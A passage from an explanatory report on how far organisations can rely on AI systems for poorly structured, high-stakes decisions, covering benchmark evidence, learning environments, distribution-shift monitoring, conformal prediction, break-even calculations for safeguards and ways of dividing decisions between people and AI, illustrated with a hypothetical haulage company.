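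AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. In effect, they tamed the question and carefully recorded what they had left out, which is the habit that Churchman complained about in operations researchers.

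This result partly supports Felin and Holweg. The agents were poor at deciding what evidence would settle a question, although they were better at thinking of hypotheses than the theory predicts. However, the comparison with people is uneven, because the original researchers had worked on their questions for months, knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and might have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave other researchers six days to work on the same questions. Those researchers might also have had their papers rejected, but they probably would not have run out of ideas in five hours, as the agents did.

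The sample is also tiny, at two questions and five runs, including two pilots. One run used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and showed nearly all the same faults, so they are probably not specific to one company's product. They may still be temporary, since developers have released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. On ARC-AGI-3, a judgement based on the models available in March would have been badly wrong by September.

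### Which kinds of difficulty these tests include

None of the tests contains all four of the properties that people run together under "wild".

| Test | Unknown or changing dynamics | Outcomes that nobody can list | Contested goals | Slow or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians against formulas | Rarely | No | No | Often, in the clinicians' own experience |
| Tetlock's political experts | Yes | No, the choices were given | No | Yes, often years |
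| Fragile Families Challenge | Little, all the families came from one study | No, six fixed outcomes | No | Six years between the data and the outcomes |
| METR's messy tasks | In some tasks | Rarely | Sometimes vague, not contested | In some tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unknown at first, but fixed | No | Unstated, not contested | No |
| ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup | In some questions | No, each question defines its outcomes | No | No, results within months |
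| Kickstarter ventures | Some | No | No | No |
| Open-ended research | Unknown, but stable | Yes | Vague, since experts differ about good papers | Partly, with expert verdicts only at the end |

The column for contested goals is unavoidably empty, because researchers can't mark an answer right or wrong if people disagree about what would make it right. The gap in the second column is more worrying. Organisers of forecasting contests remove much of the wildness before anyone makes a forecast, by deciding which event matters, setting a date and saying how they will judge the result. The haulage company's directors could probably get a good forecast of whether a particular law will pass by June, but they have much less evidence about whether an AI system would tell them to worry about that law in the first place.

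Tests of AI also seldom combine changing dynamics with slow feedback, both of which the depots have, because researchers want results before the models are out of date.

### A study that would settle more

To measure all four figures, researchers could collect several hundred decisions that organisations were about to make, such as hospitals choosing a new treatment pathway, councils changing a housing rule and firms entering a market. Independent raters would score each decision separately on the four properties before anyone knew the results, so that hindsight could not affect the ratings. They would also estimate how many similar cases existed in public records, since a problem that is new to a manager may be well documented somewhere.

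Three groups would then work on the same cases with the same documents: the people who would normally decide, AI systems working alone, and similar people using the AI systems. Each group would recommend a choice, estimate the probabilities of its possible consequences, and list the considerations most likely to change the result. Some outcomes would be known within months and others after several years. Judges would compare each list with what turned out to matter, without knowing which group had written it. Since only one option is carried out in each case, organisations with no strong preference could pick at random which group's recommendation to follow, which would give some evidence about the quality of each group's choices.

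The figure of most interest would be the difference between the two falls in accuracy:

(AI on familiar cases − AI on unfamiliar cases) − (people on familiar cases − people on unfamiliar cases).

Measuring this well requires a large study. If each answer is simply right or wrong and there are *n* cases of each kind, the standard error of the figure is at most about 1/√*n* when the groups' errors are unrelated. With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar cases, that is 10 percentage points, so chance variation could easily hide a true difference of 10 points. With 400 of each, it is 5 points. Giving every group the same cases should reduce the error somewhat, because a case that is hard for one group will often be hard for the others.

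The researchers would have to repeat the study with new cases and new human participants as the AI systems improved, to avoid the problem ForecastBench had with its 2024 superforecasters. They should also report the four figures separately, because a steeper fall in accuracy would not by itself make the AI system the worse choice. If people were more accurate on the unfamiliar cases, an organisation would still need to know whether its staff could recognise those cases in advance, which Meehl's clinicians did poorly.

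## Deciding how far to rely on an AI system when the stakes are high

The distinction between tame and wild problems can guide a decision only if people can tell beforehand which kind they face. For decades, psychologists have studied the similar question of when experience teaches people the right lessons. Their findings are relevant to AI too, because a system trained on past cases can learn the wrong lessons in much the same way.

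### Learning the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop the disease, and he was always right because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is plentiful and accurate.

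*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. The environment is kind if the two match apart from chance differences, and wicked if they differ systematically. Suppose a personnel manager hires applicants by their test scores. She never learns how low scorers would have performed, because she didn't hire them. The high scorers may do well because the company gives them excellent mentors. The local university may also have lowered its standards without her knowledge, so past applicants are a poor guide to this year's.

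All three problems affect models as well as managers, and more data of the same kind does not solve them. Ten thousand more records of people the company hired would contain nothing about the people it rejected. However, Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind rather than wicked if people can learn the pattern of change from experience, as they do with the seasons.

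Organisations can sometimes make an environment kinder. A lender could approve 200 applicants at random from those it would normally refuse. If it lent each £1,000 and lost 30 per cent of the money, it would pay £60,000 to find out whether its cut-off was right. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies the idea to system design. He quotes Anatoly Dyatlov, who asked after the Chernobyl accident how operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Brooker wants designers to build systems whose operators can learn the right lessons from ordinary use, though he accepts that large systems will always have states that nobody has seen.

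This advice is useful, but it is not a test for wildness, because the personnel manager can't compare this year's applicants with last year's in ways she hasn't thought of.

### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. The paper sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. There must be stable relations between signs the expert can notice and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those relations.

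Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and interviewers later identified the signs they used. Someone picking individual shares has little chance of developing such a skill, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he continued to feel that way. Kahneman and Klein also warn that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. An experienced fire commander may misjudge a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding, because few commanders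 have seen such a fire.

They think genuine experts are good at noticing when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. If so, a manager will learn more by asking staff what is odd about a case than by asking how sure they are.

For replacing human judgement with an algorithm, Kahneman and Klein list five conditions:

1. The organisation is confident that it has the right list of variables.
2. It has a reliable measure of the outcome.
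3. It has a body of similar cases.
4. The benefits justify the cost of building the algorithm.
5. Changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

Lorry routing meets all five conditions, but the depots for driverless freight fail at least the first, third and fifth. The list does not rule out algorithms just because outcomes are hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms for personal loans, where the signs of default are weak, because a formula uses weak signs more consistently than a loan officer does.

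The fifth condition is the closest to wildness and the hardest to check. An organisation could build its model on data from 2006 to 2015, then test it on the following ten years to see whether it would have kept working as conditions changed. Failing this test would be a clear warning, but passing it would be less informative because the next change may be of a different kind. Managers could also check, without using statistics, whether the laws, suppliers or technology behind the old data have changed.

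### What monitoring can detect

Once a system is in use, a shift detector can compare new cases with those the model was built on. This can be done before results are known, but the detector may flag differences that do no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, using models that make predictions from tables of data. They counted a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Three detectors caught at least 95 per cent of the shifts on most of the datasets with harmful shifts, but they also raised false alarms at least 90 per cent of the time on most of those with harmless shifts.

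Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector that briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on new cases while still getting some old ones right. This is easier when the new cases differ from the old ones. The detector had the best balance between catching harmful changes and avoiding false alarms, but it still went off almost every time on a set of bank marketing data that they had classed as harmless. Accuracy on that data had fallen by 4.4 points, and some banks might want to be warned of a drop that size.

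The detector does not cover changes in how the facts relate to the outcome. Suppose the haulage company's customers order the same loads as before, but more of them are going bankrupt. The company cannot see this in the orders and will find out only when bills go unpaid.

Managers also can't tell from an alarm what to do. A hospital's patients may seem to have become sicker because the hospital serves a new district, or because a laboratory has started reporting results in different units. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the data. They reproduce each on old cases with known outcomes to estimate how much accuracy the model has lost and how much a repair would recover. Separating the two generally improved their estimates, though the faults in their tests were simulated.

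Calibration checks compare a model's predictions directly with results. If a bank estimated a 10 per cent chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 100 should have defaulted. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the aim of monitoring as detecting an excessive rise in a model's error as quickly as possible while limiting false alarms. Measuring error directly avoids most alarms about harmless shifts, but results often come late. A company that signs 40 contracts a month and learns after six months whether they are profitable will have signed 240 before it sees the first results.

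#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range around its next prediction. Suppose the haulage company compares 99 predicted journey times with the actual times and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the ninetieth error is 8 minutes, the company puts 8 minutes either side of its next prediction, and the range has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true time. The method works even for a bad model, because larger errors produce a wider range.

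The guarantee holds only if the new journey is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that the hundred journeys were equally likely to occur in any order. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that this assumption is hard to verify and often false in practice.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first months of the pandemic, and tested them on data from after July. For each case, conformal prediction produced a shortlist of answers that was supposed to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. The share of shortlists that included it fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard shift detectors flagged all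 eight tasks but were almost no help in predicting which would fail.

Lee found that models relying heavily on a single variable tended to fail worst, and developers could check for such reliance before deployment. The pattern held across 16 tasks, eight of them from outside supply chains, but that is a small number. One of the models that relied more on a single variable hardly got worse, and the check was much less informative for neural networks.

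A fall in coverage, the share of ranges or shortlists that contain the right answer, can serve as a warning. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports coverage of 22 to 25 per cent, against a target of 90, when kidney-disease models were applied to a new group of patients. One model gave a single confident answer for every patient and was wrong for about three quarters of them. The paper calls the fall in coverage an immediate signal, but staff can't calculate coverage until they know the patients' true diagnoses.

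Ranges can have correct coverage on average and still often be wrong for one group. If they are right for 95 per cent of 900 ordinary patients and 45 per cent of 100 unusual ones, they are right for 90 per cent overall. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the overall guarantee does not extend to subgroups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests collecting new calibration cases for each new setting. A hospital that serves a new district can do this, but the haulage company can't collect cases from a market that doesn't exist yet.

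None of these methods can certify the frame, because each one compares only facts that somebody chose to record.

### Twenty years without a break

Suppose the haulage company is considering a program that would set the prices of its long-term contracts. The company expects the program to save it £2 million a year. If a structural break changed the relation between its costs and its prices, the company would sign many bad contracts before anyone noticed, and would lose £30 million more than if its staff had set the prices. No such break has happened in the 20 years for which it has records.

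If *p* is the chance of a break in any one year, the average yearly gain from automation, in millions of pounds, is

2 − 30*p*.

The company breaks even when *p* is 2/30, or 6.7 per cent. To see whether the record rules out a higher chance, it can ask how large *p* could be before 20 quiet years became very surprising. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value at which they would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

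(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9 per cent.

The bound is more than twice the break-even chance of 6.7 per cent, and the company would need 44 quiet years to bring it below that level. But an upper bound is a cautious figure. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a break next year at 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, which would make automation worth about £0.6 million a year. The company could therefore reasonably use the same record to argue for or against automation.

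Now suppose the company also pays £0.4 million a year to monitor the program and keep a small team that can take over pricing. These safeguards would cut the loss from a break to £10 million. The average yearly gain becomes

1.6 − 10*p*,

and the break-even chance rises to 16 per cent, above the upper bound.

| Yearly chance of a break | Average yearly gain from automation alone | Average yearly gain with safeguards |
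|---|---|---|
| 1% | £1.7m | £1.5m |
| 4.5% | £0.6m | £1.1m |
| 6.7% | £0 | £0.9m |
| 13.9% | −£2.2m | £0.2m |
| 20% | −£4.0m | −£0.4m |

The safeguards are worth their price whenever the chance of a break is above 2 per cent. The company no longer has to decide between the cautious figure and Laplace's, because both favour automation with safeguards. (These are averages. If a £10 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should refuse even a favourable bet.)

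#### What the calculation assumes

The upper bound assumes that the chance of a break is the same every year and that using the program does not raise it. A wild problem may violate either assumption. If the chance was 1 per cent for two decades and a new technology has just raised it to 20 per cent, the company's records would look the same as they do now, but automation would lose money even with the safeguards. The program itself could raise the chance if, for instance, customers learned to exploit its prices.

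The other assumption is that the years are independent. If the whole period was one long calm spell, the company may have closer to one observation than to 20. With a single observation, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. The effective number of observations is probably somewhere between one and 20, but the company can't work it out from its records.

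The company can examine the loss figure more easily than the chance of a break. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) distinguishes "insurance", which reduces the damage from a bad event, from "protection", which makes the event less likely. The pricing team is insurance. So was the fire plan at Notre-Dame in Paris, which relied on a fast response because sprinklers were difficult to install in the old roof. When the cathedral caught fire in 2019, a confusing alarm system and an inexperienced guard delayed the response by 30 minutes, and a pipe meant to bring in water leaked. Firefighters saved most of the building, but the roof and spire were lost.

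A pricing team that has not priced a contract for five years may be in a similar state. If its response is so slow that a break costs £20 million instead of £10 million, the break-even chance falls to 8 per cent, well below the upper bound. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* suggests that companies should occasionally give people tasks that AI could do, so that they keep the skills they would need in an emergency. This wastes some time every month, but the fallback needs it to work.

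### Ways of acting without a reliable model

#### Splitting off the tame parts

A wild decision often contains tame ones. In an example from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a company considering a move into wellness products can use analytical models to test advertisements and prices, while its leaders deliberate about the move itself. The haulage company could likewise use a program to calculate how much electricity each possible depot would need.

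The drawback of splitting a problem is the work of putting the parts back together. Splitting fails when the answer to a part depends on an assumption about the whole. A program can find the best six sites for depots, but if the market supports only one, the best single site may not be among the six. Splitting also fails, as Churchman feared, when a careful answer about electricity makes the board feel that someone has dealt with demand.

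#### Using AI for options and people for the choice

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes an insurer considering reorganising around types of customer instead of types of product. Generative AI gathered evidence on earlier reorganisations, set out a few scenarios, and pointed to conflicts between the company's stated strategy and its spending. The leaders still had to decide what they were willing to give up.

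This takes more of the leaders' time than accepting a recommendation would. It can also give the system more influence than they intended. Kahneman and Klein describe anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they happen to have seen. If an experimenter first asks people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, their estimates of its price can be expected to be about $35,000 higher than if the question mentions $30,000. If a board begins with an AI system's demand forecast, its own estimates may move towards that forecast, even if it thinks it is only considering its options.

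A simple precaution is to ask the people on a team what could go wrong before asking an AI system. In a "premortem", a method Klein developed, team members imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, beginning with the leader. This helps people voice doubts they might otherwise suppress once an organisation has committed itself. The team could then ask an AI system for further reasons to add to their own list, not to replace it.

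#### Robust decision-making

Decision-makers can look for a plan that does acceptably in many possible futures instead of forecasting the future. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed this approach, called robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts calculate how a plan would turn out in many scenarios and search for the conditions under which it does badly. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

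One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result in a scenario and the best result available there. The haulage company might estimate its profits over five years, in millions of pounds, as follows:

| Plan | Fast growth | Slow growth | Ban on driverless lorries | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build six depots | 40 | −10 | −30 | 30 |
| Rent one and expand if demand appears | 25 | 2 | −3 | 15 |
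| Wait | 5 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Renting one depot has the smallest maximum regret, and the board can see this without agreeing on how likely each scenario is. The cost is £15 million of profit if growth is fast.

The method is only as reliable as its list of scenarios, because a scenario that nobody thinks of has no effect on the result. Suppose somebody adds a scenario in which the first company to build a network captures the whole market, so that building earns £80 million, renting £30 million and waiting nothing. The largest regret from renting rises to £50 million, and building six depots becomes the preferred plan.

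#### Staged and reversible deployment

The haulage company could run its pricing program silently for six months, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. It could then show the prices to staff as suggestions, let the program price a tenth of new contracts, and expand from there. Managers should write down beforehand what result would make them stop, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

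Caution costs the company about £1.8 million a year in lost savings while the program sets only a tenth of the prices. Small trials also tend to miss rare failures. If one contract in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a trial of 100 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a bad one. A trial during a calm period gives little evidence of how the program would perform in a crisis, and it can't reveal problems that appear only when every haulier uses a similar program.

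Switching off an AI system does not reverse the commitments a company made while using it. A five-year contract remains in force after the company stops using the program that priced it, and Zillow still owned thousands of houses when it stopped buying them. A company that uses AI to price contracts might gain more safety from signing shorter ones than from running a longer trial.

#### Simple rules

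A rule such as "sign no fixed-price contract for longer than two years" needs no forecast, is quick to apply, and is something colleagues can plan around. In Agrawal and colleagues' mathematical model, better predictions lead organisations to replace fixed rules with case-by-case decisions and to spend less on insurance and protection. Rules remain attractive when a wrong decision would be especially damaging.

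This seems right if an organisation knows how good its predictions are, as the model assumes. In a wild problem, it may not know this. After several years of accurate forecasts, a company might drop its safeguards just before the forecasts fail.

Rules cost money whenever an exception would have been profitable, and they can stay in force after they stop being useful. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a town that requires brick buildings because of wolves and keeps the requirement long after the wolves have gone. Rules therefore need a review date. A rule based on a measure such as last year's fuel price can also fail in a structural break, just as a complex model can, though people may find the fault sooner in the rule.

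#### Human review

When the stakes are high, organisations often have a person approve each of the system's decisions. Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms need human supervision, but they cite evidence of automation bias, the tendency of people to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

Review becomes nominal when the reviewer has no realistic chance of changing the result. A clerk who checks 240 prices in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If one price in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the clerk will see one about every four days, after approving nearly a thousand sound ones. A clerk who has to justify every rejection to a manager, but never an approval, has another reason to approve. The company then pays a salary for very little protection, although it can blame the clerk when a wrong price gets through.

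Managers can measure this by inserting known errors. If the clerk catches 20 of 50, review removes about 40 per cent of errors of that kind, and managers should not count on it for more. They could also have the clerk spend longer on fewer cases and look for facts the program lacks, such as a customer's plan to close a factory. Recording how each override turns out would show whether the clerk has found real exceptions or, like Meehl's clinicians, is spoiling good predictions.

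### Schemes for dividing decisions between people and AI

Several writers have proposed schemes for deciding which of these methods suits which decision. In one from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, managers ask whether the goal is clear, they have good data, past relationships will hold, they can write down the boundaries of the problem, results come quickly, and they can easily reverse the decision. If most answers are yes, analytical AI can recommend what to do. If most are no, AI should only gather evidence and bring out assumptions.

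*Do we have the knowledge we need?* divides control into three levels, with the AI system, a person or both in charge. The level depends on whether the task is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is, how many solutions are possible, and what knowledge the company has recorded. For example, an AI system can inspect the paint on car parts by itself, but a person should supervise when a new part arrives. In choosing the site of a new factory, the AI system should have at most shared control.

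The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes a scheme by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that sorts tasks by how easy they are to automate and how easy the results are to check. Tasks that are easy to automate but hard to check fall in a "runaway risk zone". The article also describes a model by Joshua Gans, one of the economists behind the work on insurance and protection. Gans compares using AI to crossing a river on a bridge of planks, some of which wobble. If people can't tell which planks will wobble, they may sensibly avoid the bridge, even when most of it is sound. Making errors easier to predict can therefore be as valuable as making them rarer.

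The entries below apply each scheme to the haulage company's decisions, and other readers might fill in some of them differently.

| Decision | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | *Do we have the knowledge we need?* | Catalini, Hui and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing lorries | AI recommends | AI in charge | Easy to automate and to check |
| Pricing long contracts | AI recommends, with four yeses out of six | Shared, because mistakes are costly | Easy to automate, hard to check how the prices would hold up in a structural break |
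| Building depots | AI gathers evidence | People in charge, or shared | Easy to produce a plan, hard to check it |

The six questions and Kahneman and Klein's list agree about the lorries, which are an easy case, and differ most about the contracts. Contract pricing has a clear goal, good data, definite boundaries and, in ordinary years, fairly quick results, so it passes the six questions with four yeses and two noes. But the two noes are about whether past relationships will hold and whether the company can undo its mistakes, and these are the sources of the £30 million loss. Counting answers works badly here because one no can matter more than four yeses. Kahneman and Klein's list is safer because it requires an algorithm to meet all five conditions.

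There is little evidence that the schemes improve decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East supports its questions with two cases from its contributors' own work with companies, and *Do we have the knowledge we need?* applies its scheme to two examples from manufacturing. Neither makes a comparison with organisations that decided in some other way. Kahneman and Klein draw on extensive research on expertise, but they did not test their list for algorithms as a way of choosing them. A company could at least have several managers score the same decision separately. If their scores differ widely, the result depends mostly on who does the scoring.

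### Where the rival views lead to the same action

People who disagree about AI and wild problems would give the haulage company much of the same advice. Recht would let a program route the lorries because the aim is clear and measurable, and Simon would regard the task as well structured. Most of them could also accept renting a depot for a year. Felin and Holweg could support it as an experiment to test a theory. Simon would see it as a way to gather facts that are in nobody's memory. Arrhenius and Roussos, who doubt that "wicked" is a useful label, would presumably welcome collecting evidence instead of calling the market too complex to study.

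People would similarly agree about safeguards for the pricing program. Someone who thinks a structural break has a 4 per cent chance each year and someone who thinks the chance is 12 per cent would both pay for monitoring and a fallback.

Suppose a company faces a decision that it can neither test nor take in stages, because the owner of the only suitable site for a freight terminal will sell this week or not at all. An experienced director has a theory about why the terminal will succeed, but an AI system with a good forecasting record gives it a 25 per cent chance. Felin and Holweg's argument gives the board some reason to back the director, at least if the theory explains what others have missed. Someone impressed by recent forecasting contests would give more weight to the system's forecast. Sunstein would doubt both forecasts, and might advise the board to buy only if the company could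 absorb the loss if the terminal failed.

The optimist and Fauriat also disagree about when to remove safeguards. If the pricing program performs well for five years, an optimist might disband the team and save part of the £0.4 million. Fauriat would reply that five good years within the frame are no evidence about what lies outside it. The optimist could fairly ask what evidence would ever be enough, since the company can't pay for every imaginable precaution. Whether five good years are enough depends on how well the program handled real changes in that time, and on how quickly the company could rebuild the team if it needed to.

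Even people who agree about forecasts would disagree about how to choose the incinerator's site, and trials and fallbacks can't resolve that disagreement. Levine would want the towns to choose the site themselves, while someone who thinks the best site is simply the one that does the least harm might adopt an AI system's ranking.
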